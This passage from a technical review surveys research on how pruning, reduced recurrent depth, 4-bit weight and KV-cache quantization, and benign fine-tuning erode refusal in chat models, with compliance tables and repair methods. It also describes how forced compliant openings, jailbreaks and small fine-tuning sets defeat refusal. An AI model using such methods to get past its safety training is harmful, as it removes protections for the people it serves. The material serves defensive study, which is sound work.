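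Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of harmful response $x$, so the score estimates how deleting the weight would change the model's ability to produce that response. They deleted the weights that most supported harmful responses, but kept any that were also important for ordinary instructions.

Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful responses under several jailbreaks. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network did not. The pruned models went back to refusing even when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. When the researchers also removed refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

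The models kept most of their scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding tests, so that incoherence is different from general damage. Instruction following declined most, and the models refused more harmless requests. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks.

Refusal and the writing of harmful answers therefore depend on largely separate weights. Orgad and colleagues also found that refusal could be traced to a short run of layers, while harmful generation was spread more widely. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, harmful generation could not be separated from other abilities, beyond what refusal explained, until the DPO stage. This suggests that preference training changes more than refusal, although the researchers could not fully separate its effect from that of more training in general.

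*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also reports that pruning aimed at unsafe behaviour raised refusal on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. Those figures alone don't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

Patel and colleagues tried to protect refusal during ordinary pruning. They modified Probe Pruning, a method that selects input channels of a weight matrix to drop while the model is running. Their version records which channels are most active on harmful prompts, and reserves places for them among the channels it keeps when a new prompt produces a similar pattern. They report that, with 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 57% of harmful prompts, compared with 38% under Probe Pruning and 32% under random pruning. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives different values for some related accuracy figures in its text and table. The method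 also never prunes the first six or last three layers, so the results don't show whether those layers matter more for refusal.

### Running the same layers fewer times

In a recurrent-depth model, one block of layers runs several times, and each run, or loop, takes the previous one's output as its input. With $x$ as the prompt and $h_k$ as the internal state after $k$ loops:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x)$$

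Every loop uses the same weights $f$, so an operator can choose the number of loops when running the model, and fewer loops use less compute. Azizi and colleagues tested how changing the number of loops affects refusal in four Ouro models, which were built for four loops, and in Huginn-0125, which was trained with an average of 32.

The researchers used 260 harmful prompts, 200 harmless prompts and 120 school mathematics problems. An automated judge and a check for refusal phrases scored the replies. To keep broken text from distorting the results, they dropped any reply in which more than 25% of three-word sequences had already appeared or more than 2% of neighbouring words were duplicates. As a control, they removed layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model.

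| Model and depth | Maths accuracy | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Replies to harmful prompts kept by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 4 loops | 0.775 | 0.827 | 0.038 | 100% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 2 loops | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.205 | 99% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, 1 loop | 0.308 | 0.133 | 0.622 | 38% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 4 loops | 0.800 | 0.834 | 0.035 | 100% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 2 loops | 0.783 | 0.801 | 0.054 | 100% |
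| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, 1 loop | 0.517 | 0.463 | 0.344 | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.089 | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, half its layers | 0.008 | −0.046 | 0.062 | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a quarter of its layers | 0.000 | −0.041 | 0.047 | 82% |

At two loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy in mathematics, but harmful compliance rose from 0.038 to 0.205. An operator who checked only mathematics would miss this fivefold rise, though the multiple is large partly because the starting rate was low. The refusal gap changed less, falling to 78% of its original size. The larger Ouro model changed little at two loops and lost much of its refusal only at one loop.

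The evidence that refusal fails before other abilities is mixed. At one loop, all three models in the main comparison had lost a larger share of their refusal gap than of their mathematical ability, but the difference was statistically clear only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, and the filter had removed most of that model's replies to harmful prompts. Another test compared the probabilities of a complying sentence and a refusal without generating text. It confirmed the effect in the two 1.4-billion-parameter models but found none in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

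Ouro-1.4B-Thinking detected harmful requests almost as well after one loop as at its full depth of four. A probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.967 after one loop, compared with 0.986 at full depth. The refusal direction changed more, with a cosine similarity of only 0.486 between the directions after one loop and after four. Adding the full-depth direction to the one-loop state raised the refusal gap from −0.170 to 0.220, while adding a random direction of the same length raised it only to −0.050. In two other Ouro models, the same intervention increased refusal of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts, so it did little to separate the two.

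The ordinary Qwen3 model failed in a different way. With half or a quarter of its layers, it solved almost no mathematics problems, and the scorer counted more than 93% of its replies to both harmful and harmless prompts as refusals. Azizi and colleagues describe the cut-down model as neither refusing nor helping. Most of these replies passed the repetition filter, so the filter misses some kinds of broken text.

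The researchers also tried smaller cuts, because comparing a working model with a destroyed one is not very informative. With two of its 28 layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its mathematics performance. Mathematics also declined before refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with one layer removed. Only 35% of Qwen3's replies to harmful prompts passed the filter after the two-layer cut, but the order matches Dhoka and colleagues' results, in which mathematics collapsed before refusal.

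### Training refusal at random depths

Two ways to restore refusal without retraining failed. The Ouro models can vary how many loops they run before stopping, but they ran almost the same number on harmful and harmless prompts. Setting one number of loops for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones also helped little, even when the researchers supplied the correct labels.

Changing the training worked better. Standard safety fine-tuning applies the loss $\mathcal{L}$ only to the output of the final loop, $r$. The alternative picks a loop at random for each example, so on average it trains every depth equally:

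$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \mathcal{L}(h_k)$$

Azizi and colleagues trained Ouro-1.4B both ways with LoRA on the same 2,400 examples, half of which were refusals of harmful prompts. The table shows the results at one loop.

| Training | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.270 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.433 |
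| Final loop only | 0.009 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.317 |
| Random loops | 0.008 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.300 |

Both methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance, but final-loop training did so by making the model refuse almost everything. Random-loop training gave a larger refusal gap with all three random seeds. At full depth, it raised the gap from 0.737 to 0.797 and left math accuracy at 0.783. However, the one-loop model refused 58.5% of harmless prompts and solved fewer problems than before.

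Huginn-0125 refused poorly as released, so the researchers first had to give it safety training. With final-loop training, harmful compliance was 0.031 at 32 loops but 0.194 at four. Random-loop training kept it at or below 0.040 at every depth from 1 to 32 loops. From 4 to 32 loops, the refusal gap with random-loop training was well above the released model's but 0.04 to 0.07 below the gap with final-loop training. At one and two loops, random-loop training gave the larger gap, although it was almost zero at one loop. Compared with final-loop training, random-loop training therefore improved the distinction between harmful and harmless requests at every depth in Ouro, but only at one and two loops in Huginn.

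### What selective loss reveals about depth

Running fewer loops removes no weights, so a missing safety layer cannot explain why Ouro refuses less. The later loops must do something that is necessary for refusal but not for detecting harm. This fits the idea that a model recognizes a harmful request early and turns that recognition into a refusal later. Li and Harris's results from skipping upper layers in an ordinary transformer also fit this idea.

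Whether a shortened model loses refusal but keeps its general abilities may depend on how it was trained. Ouro can stop after any loop, and FlexiDepth's added components learn to preserve ordinary output when layers are missing. Both can still answer questions at reduced depth, but their safety training did not cover those depths. Qwen3 was not trained to work with missing layers, so it lost its general abilities first. The success of random-loop training supports this explanation, but Ouro and Qwen3 also differ in data and architecture, so comparing them does not prove it.

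Knowing which layers are safety layers is therefore not enough to predict how pruning will affect refusal. Deleting an early layer could remove the signal that a request is harmful, deleting a late one could stop the model from acting on that signal, and either deletion could damage the model generally. To separate these effects, researchers would need to delete equal numbers of early and late layers from the same chat model, then compare coherence, general ability and refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, which none of these studies does.

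## What quantization does to refusal

Quantization disturbs the whole network, so an engineer cannot protect refusal just by choosing which layers to cut. Whether refusal survives depends on which numbers the engineer rounds, how coarsely, and sometimes the exact pattern of rounding errors.

### Rounding to a grid

With $b$ bits, a number can take one of $2^b$ values. The usual method spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in a group. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, write the method with a step size $s$ and an offset $z$:

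$$s = \frac{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad z = \text{round}\left(-\frac{x_{\min}}{s}\right)$$

$$x_q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s} + z\right),\, 0,\, 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = (x_q - z)\,s$$

The computer stores the integer $x_q$ and calculates with $\hat{x}$. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.28 to 0.32. Four bits divide this range into 15 steps of 0.04, so a weight of 0.13 is rounded to 0.12. If the group also contained one weight of 1.52, the step would grow to 0.12, and the largest possible error for every other weight would triple.

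Engineers use quantization on weights and on the key-value (KV) cache. Weight quantization rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so the errors are the same for every prompt. Cache quantization rounds the keys and values that every layer stores for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Attention uses a token's key to compute its relevance, and the value contains the information that attention passes on. In long conversations, the cache can take up most of the memory. Rounding it leaves the weights unchanged, but the errors vary with the text.

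### Two opposite shifts from 4-bit weights

Kaya tested the 4-bit weights of three chat models in November 2026 and fixed the main tests in advance, in dated commits to a private repository. In one test, the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue the reply. In the other, the free start, the models wrote their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts.

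With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful output for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an automated judge. That is a rise of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). The rise was 11.0 points when measured with Llama Guard and 19.4 points with human labels, though the interval for the human labels was wide (6.0 to 33.4). All three measures show a rise, but its size is uncertain.

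Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift with a forced start. With a free start, it complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. Its compliance had risen by 10.0 points on an earlier development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but it rose by only 3.8 points on the 400 new ones. Kaya might have reported a third effect from the development set alone.

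The 8-bit controls showed no clear shift. General damage does not explain the 4-bit results. Kaya measured this damage by how well each quantized model predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts. By that measure, Llama-3.2-3B was the least damaged of the three models, yet it had the largest free-start shift. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, did the most general damage to Qwen2.5-3B but left its forced-start behaviour unchanged.

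### Changing the pattern of the error

A 4-bit model's weights are the original weights $W$ plus a rounding error $E$. To test whether any other disturbance of the same size would have the same effect on refusal, Kaya built full-precision models with artificial errors. The mirror version, $W - E$, reverses the sign of every error. The shuffled versions rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights. The Gaussian versions use random noise of the same overall size, and the scaled versions use half or twice the real error.

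| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the error alone does not explain its effect. If it did, the shuffled and Gaussian versions would have shifted each model about as far as the real error did, and in the same direction, but these six random versions averaged +0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect. Neither result for the reversed error is statistically clear by itself, but both differ clearly from the result for the real error. Scaling the error changed the effect roughly in proportion.

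The case is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so part of the real shift may come from the mix of error sizes rather than from which weight received which error. Six random versions also give only a rough idea of the effect of a typical error of this size.

Half the real quantization error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant but barely affected its general predictions. A developer who checked only those predictions would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

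These controls alter the whole network, so they cannot show which layers produced the shifts. Kaya also measured movement along the refusal direction at the start of the reply. The real quantization error moved both models along it in the way their behaviour would suggest, but it did so even in tests where their behaviour stayed the same.

### Why audits of quantized models disagree

If the pattern of the error matters, audits that treat "4-bit" as a single condition will disagree, and they do.

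*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven were 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to decide how to round. In seven of the eleven, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while text-quality scores fell by less than 2 points or rose. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for running models locally, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.73 points. In the two cases where Kaya found a significant shift with the default 4-bit build, Q4_K_M also produced no significant shift.

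The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 22.7 points after AWQ and 20.9 points after GPTQ. In Kaya's free-start test, AWQ had no clear effect, and GPTQ made the model 5.2 points less compliant. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests, while Kaya used jailbreaks and different builds, so knowing the method is not enough to predict even the direction of the change.

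The effect of quantization can also reverse depending on the type of prompt. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites work by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantization made models more resistant to attacks developed on other models but more vulnerable to direct attacks.

Some audits find almost no effect. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, gave six models 313 forbidden requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, the share of harmful replies stayed the same in two models and fell by 1 to 3 percentage points in the other four. They tested only one 4-bit format and did not supply compliant openings, so they could have missed a shift like the one in Qwen2.5-3B.

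### Rounding the cache

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the cache. For nine of these models, the table shows how many of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench the model refused at each precision.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
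| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% | 74.6% | 16.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 93.5% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 49.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |

The precision at which refusal fails varies widely between models. Xu and colleagues place the threshold at 6 bits for Qwen-2.5-7B and at 2 bits for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, so no very compact setting is safe for every model.

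Their main measure is the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{requests refused at 16 bits and answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{requests refused at 16 bits}}$$

The flip rate doesn't count requests that switch from compliance to refusal. For Mistral-7B at 4 bits it is 15.2%, which Xu and colleagues present as a loss of refusals that ordinary quality checks would miss. That is about 50 requests, but the total number of refusals fell by only about 6, so roughly 44 other requests must have switched from compliance to refusal. As in Kaya's 8-bit controls, many individual verdicts changed while the overall refusal rate hardly changed.

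The largest collapse extends beyond safety. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went from 6.5 at full precision to 1,803 with a 6-bit cache and about 45,000 with a 4-bit one. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the model's pass rate fell from 69.5% to 16.8% at 6 bits.

At 4 bits, the classifier also counted 97.2% of Qwen's replies to harmless XSTest prompts as refusals, compared with 4.8% at full precision. Greater permissiveness alone can't explain why a model would refuse almost all harmless requests but few harmful ones. Garbled text may explain this pattern, although human annotators told to count garbled replies as refusals found nearly the same flip rate on AdvBench.

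In most of the other cases where refusal collapsed, quantization also damaged the model in general. At 3 bits, perplexity rose about ninefold in DeepSeek-7B and fivefold in Phi-3.5-mini, the two models that lost the most refusals at that precision apart from Qwen-2.5-7B. At 2 bits, it rose at least ninefold in every model. But Llama-3.1-8B lost no refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold.

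The best evidence for a selective loss comes from Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7, and it did not refuse more of the harmless XSTest prompts than before.

Caches with the same nominal precision can also differ in how much they weaken refusal. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a common program for serving models, with two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. The refusal rate on 100 AdvBench requests fell from 99% to 93% with one and to 69% with the other. Their simulated 8-bit cache, which used evenly spaced values, caused almost no loss.

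### Rounding one layer at a time

To find the layers responsible, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer's cache to 3 bits, left the others at 16, and repeated this for each layer. They used 63 of their own prompts, consisting of harmful requests, attempts to extract private information, and jailbreaks.

Rounding layer 0 of Qwen-2.5-7B flipped 33 of the model's 48 refusals, or 68.8%. Rounding any other layer flipped at most 20.8%. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% of refusals when rounded, but the largest share was only 23.5%, at layer 31.

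Xu and colleagues also rounded layers cumulatively, starting from the bottom of the network. Qwen lost most of its refusals after one layer. Mistral-7B reached a flip rate of 81.6% after four layers, and Yi reached 73.5% after ten.

In eight of the nine main models, rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage from rounding both keys and values. Errors in the keys change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they can affect how it processes a request even when the values are intact.

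The wide spread in Yi depends on the prompts. Yi refused only 34 of the 63 prompts at full precision, so four changed replies were enough to put a layer above 10%. When Xu and colleagues repeated the scan on AdvBench, no layer of Yi exceeded 5.9%. Layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.6% to 3.1% but was still that model's worst layer. Layer 0 of Qwen rose to 82.9%, making it the best-supported result of the scan.

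Even that result does not show that refusal is located in layer 0. Errors in layer 0 pass to every layer above it, and the scan counted refusals without testing whether other abilities failed too. Qwen's general performance also collapses when the whole cache is rounded, so layer 0 may matter for nearly everything the model does.

### How a shared scale can erase a signal

Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to channels, the individual dimensions of the key and value vectors. Some channels have far larger ranges than others. If all the channels in a layer share a scale, the widest one sets the step size for the rest.

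Suppose one channel has a range of 30 and another, which helps to signal refusal, runs from −0.75 to 0.75, a range of 1.5. Quantizing to 4 bits divides a range into 15 steps. If the channels share a scale, each step is $30/15 = 2$, so every value in the refusal channel rounds to 0 and the signal disappears. If each channel has its own scale, the refusal channel's step is $1.5/15 = 0.1$, which keeps most of the signal.

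Xu and colleagues measure the benefit of separate scales by Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). In theory, the average squared rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, so the share of error that separate scales remove is:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

Here $R$ is the widest range in the layer and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the channels that matter for safety. In the example, PCR is $1 - 1.5^2/30^2 = 0.9975$, so separate scales remove 99.75% of the error. If the refusal channel itself had the range of 30, PCR would be 0, because the shared scale would already fit it.

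The formula assumes that steps are small compared with a channel's range, but in this example they aren't. If the values are spread evenly between −0.75 and 0.75, a direct calculation gives 99.6%, so the conclusion still holds.

In real models nobody knows exactly which channels matter for safety. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate PCR from behaviour, using the layer where rounding flips the most refusals:

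$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate scales}}{\text{flip rate with a shared scale}}$$

The result was 54.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B, 87.5% for DeepSeek-7B and 100% for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's score is based on very little data, because its worst layer flipped only three refusals even with a shared scale.

### Whether concentration predicts fragility

Of the models in the scan, only the result for Qwen-2.5-7B suggests that models that depend on one layer lose refusal sooner.

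| Model | Worst layer | Flip rate from that layer | Layers above 10% | Refusal rate, 3-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 68.8% | 8 of 28 | 19.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4 | 51.9% | – | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1 | 33.3% | 5 of 30 | 47.7% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 | 23.5% | 33 of 48 | 74.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 12 | 19.6% | 9 of 32 | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 19.6% | 3 of 32 | 96.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 14 | 8.3% | 0 of 40 | 97.3% |
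| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 5.4% | 0 of 42 | 98.3% |

The sensitivity of a model's most sensitive layer is a poor guide to how many refusals it loses under quantization. Qwen-2.5-72B depends heavily on one layer but keeps almost all its refusals at 3 bits. The most sensitive layers of Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are equally sensitive, yet only Phi loses many refusals. The number of sensitive layers is also a poor guide, since Yi has far more of them than Phi or DeepSeek and refuses more often than either. The two models with no layer above 10% both keep most of their refusals, which suggests that low sensitivity in every layer matters more than how the sensitivity is distributed.

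The scan also rounds more coarsely than the full test, using one scale for a whole layer instead of a separate scale for each token. This is how rounding only layer 4 of Qwen-2.5-72B can flip half of the model's refusals, while a finer method can round all 80 layers and flip almost none. How fragile a layer appears in the scan therefore depends on the rounding method as well as the model.

Weight quantization gives even less support for the idea that a few layers are critical. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) measured general accuracy in nine models while restoring layers to 8 bits, starting with those that recovered the most accuracy. Recovering half of the lost accuracy took about 20% of the layers on average, and recovering 90% took about 73%. In one model, Qwen3-8B, restoring three layers recovered nearly all of it. These results do not cover refusal.

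For each layer, Prosvirnin and colleagues estimated which words the model was ready to use before it began its reply, and checked whether words about risk or refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In four of the six models, over 90% of the layers that separated them at either 16 or 4 bits did so at both. Rounding the weights therefore seems to leave the recognition of harm in roughly the same layers, but this evidence is indirect because it doesn't show which layers cause a refusal. The researchers also mention a more direct test, in which restoring the original weights in a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour. Those layers were chosen using the refusal direction, not by how well they separated the two kinds of request.

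### Repairs and their costs

Sensitive layers are more useful for choosing a fix than for predicting a failure. Xu and colleagues used PCR and the number of sensitive layers to decide whether to fix the cache by keeping selected layers at 16 bits or by giving each group of 64 channels its own scale.

| Model and cache precision | Repair | Refusals flipped, before and after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|
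| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | Layers 0 and 1 at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | Scales for groups of 64 | 91.8% → 2.7% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | Scales for groups of 64 | 51.6% → 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | Layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Scales for groups of 64 | 15.2% → 7.3% | 3% |

The tests needed to choose a repair take about 35 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and the repairs slow the model by less than 1%. Qwen's sensitivity is concentrated in a few layers, so protecting two is enough and takes little extra memory. Phi has more sensitive layers, and protecting them gives up much of the memory that quantization saves. Keeping Qwen's first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping the first two, so protecting more layers is not always better.

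PCR is a rough guide to which repair will work. Xu and colleagues also tried KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale. At 2 bits, it reduced Gemma's flip rate from 91.8% to 2.9%, as its PCR of 100% would suggest. DeepSeek also has a high PCR, but its flip rate fell only from 85.3% to 66.4%. At 4 bits, Qwen's fell from 90.3% to 13.8% despite its low PCR.

Repairs for quantized weights usually adjust the rounding or retrain a small part of the model. *Q-resafe* (2025) trains a LoRA addition to the quantized model but updates only the entries it identifies as critical for safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) changes the quantizer's objective to put extra emphasis on the tokens whose probabilities safety training changed most. It reports better safety at 4 bits with negligible loss of general ability.

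Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair refusal that earlier fine-tuning had weakened. They first train a probe at every layer of the original aligned model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then quantize the fine-tuned model one layer at a time and tune the rounding settings with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} = \|Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h}\|^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \lambda \log\left(1 + e^{-(w^\top \hat{h} + b)}\right)$$

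The first keeps the quantized layer's output on harmless requests close to the original. The second pushes the internal state for harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the boundary defined by the probe's weights $w$ and threshold $b$. The method needs only 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five data mixtures with different amounts of harmful material. The average share of harmful replies was 37.3% after fine-tuning and 7.6% after the repair, with weights and activations at 8 bits. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 47.9% to 47.2%. The repair took 1.4 GPU hours and 7 GB of memory. A simpler method leaves a safety instruction out of fine-tuning and restores it when the model is in use. With that method, the average harmful share was 12.7%, with no extra training time.

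The repair works less well as precision falls. For one mixture, harmful replies rose from 8.7% with 8-bit weights and activations to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With both at 4 bits, harmful replies fell to 2.9%, but accuracy also dropped to 28.4% and the replies became less coherent, so the fall is not evidence of a safer model. Tan and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which the repair could easily increase because it pushes requests towards the harmful side of a boundary.

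## How later fine-tuning undoes refusal

Unlike pruning and quantization, fine-tuning trains a model to imitate new examples, which can weaken refusal even when they have nothing to do with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Training on 100 or fewer harmful examples removed most of the models' refusals, and training on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened refusal, but less.

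Researchers have suggested two reasons why later fine-tuning undoes refusal. New training may overwrite earlier training (catastrophic forgetting), or training a model to be helpful may work directly against refusing. Neither idea predicts which layers should matter. Two studies from 2026 looked for those layers, and their results point to different parts of the network.

### Collapse after 100 harmless examples

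Guo and colleagues tested benign fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used each model as released and in two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They then trained all the weights on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with machine-written answers. They made five passes through the data with 20 examples per update, for a total of only 25 updates.

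The table shows the results for Llama. Each cell gives harmful compliance on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests from the 2023 study, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2%, 68.6% | 75.4%, 55.0% | 2.4%, 68.2% | 71.2%, 28.0% | 44.8%, 65.3% |
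| 256 | 0%, 66.5% | 85.7%, 52.5% | 24.5%, 67.5% | 74.8%, 30.6% | 58.8%, 64.5% |
| 10,000 | 0%, 63.1% | 59.6%, 47.2% | 11.0%, 65.3% | 67.6%, 27.6% | 31.2%, 63.2% |

Guo and colleagues report that safety collapses while ability declines mildly. This description fits Qwen, whose three versions complied with 64% to 72% of harmful requests after 100 examples, while their MMLU accuracy fell by only 3 to 5 points. Llama also refused far less often but lost little knowledge after 5,000 examples with LoRA. When they trained all of Llama's weights, however, its MMLU accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was close to the 25% that guessing would give.

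The choice of safety training method made little difference. A version of Llama trained with DPO complied with 0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 67.9% after 5,000.

The size of the loss also depends on the test. On StrongREJECT, the Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples resisted 90.5% of harmful requests before benign fine-tuning and 47.0% afterwards. The released model resisted 44.8%, so by this measure fine-tuning removed almost all the benefit of the extra safety training but did no further damage. On HEx-PHI, the same fine-tuning left the model far less safe than the released version.

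### Evidence for the last layer

To find where the damage occurred, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher sharpness for refusals before and after benign fine-tuning. It fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the matrix that produces the last layer's MLP output. For comparison, they trained another copy on science questions, fine-tuned it on the same 100 Alpaca examples, and measured sharpness for correct science answers. This sharpness rose only 1.2-fold in the last layer. They conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route near the output, where the model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal, and that benign fine-tuning disrupts this route.

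The gap between 11.2 and 1.2 may partly result from the lost refusals, because sharpness tends to rise as the measured reply becomes less likely. The fine-tuned model had stopped giving most of its refusals, while the science model still answered 77.4% of questions correctly, down from 90.9%, so a larger rise for refusals is unsurprising. The lost refusals do not explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the last layer still stands out.

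Guo and colleagues also used a logit lens, which converts the vector after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and upper layers, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and stayed higher. They infer that fine-tuning overrides the refusal signal without erasing it. Their patching results fit this account, but patches near the output tend to restore refusal wherever the damage began.

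### How easily refusal returns

If fine-tuning only overrides refusal, a little training should bring it back. Ten safety examples were enough to return harmful compliance to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example version. Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without any training, by starting each reply with an apology. In Llama, this cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

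*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar conclusion by examining how a model's loss on harmful content varies as its weights change. Fine-tuning left this pattern largely intact, which suggests that safety behaviour had shifted to less influential parts of the weights rather than disappeared.

Quick recovery is only limited evidence that refusal training survived, because a model that had never learned to refuse might also learn to do so from 10 examples. Lee and colleagues' probes suggest that pretraining already teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so it would only have to learn to refuse the harmful ones. Giving the same 10 examples to a base model would test this. A model without refusal training might also refuse when its reply begins with an apology, since language models tend to continue a reply in the way it began.

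The recovered models may also have refused too much. The recovery tests covered general knowledge, science questions and reading comprehension but not over-refusal.

Repairing a compromised model's safety can take little compute. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) cites a method called RESTA, which restores much of the lost safety by adding a "safety vector" to the model's weights. Because the vector comes from outside the model, RESTA's success does not show that the model's own refusal mechanism survived.

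### Reasoning training and the decision to refuse

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, studied a different kind of harmless data, 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems, each with a long chain of thought. After LoRA fine-tuning on this data, harmful compliance rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B.

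To separate safety-related changes from general ones, they compared each layer's change on 300 harmful prompts with its change on 300 Alpaca prompts:

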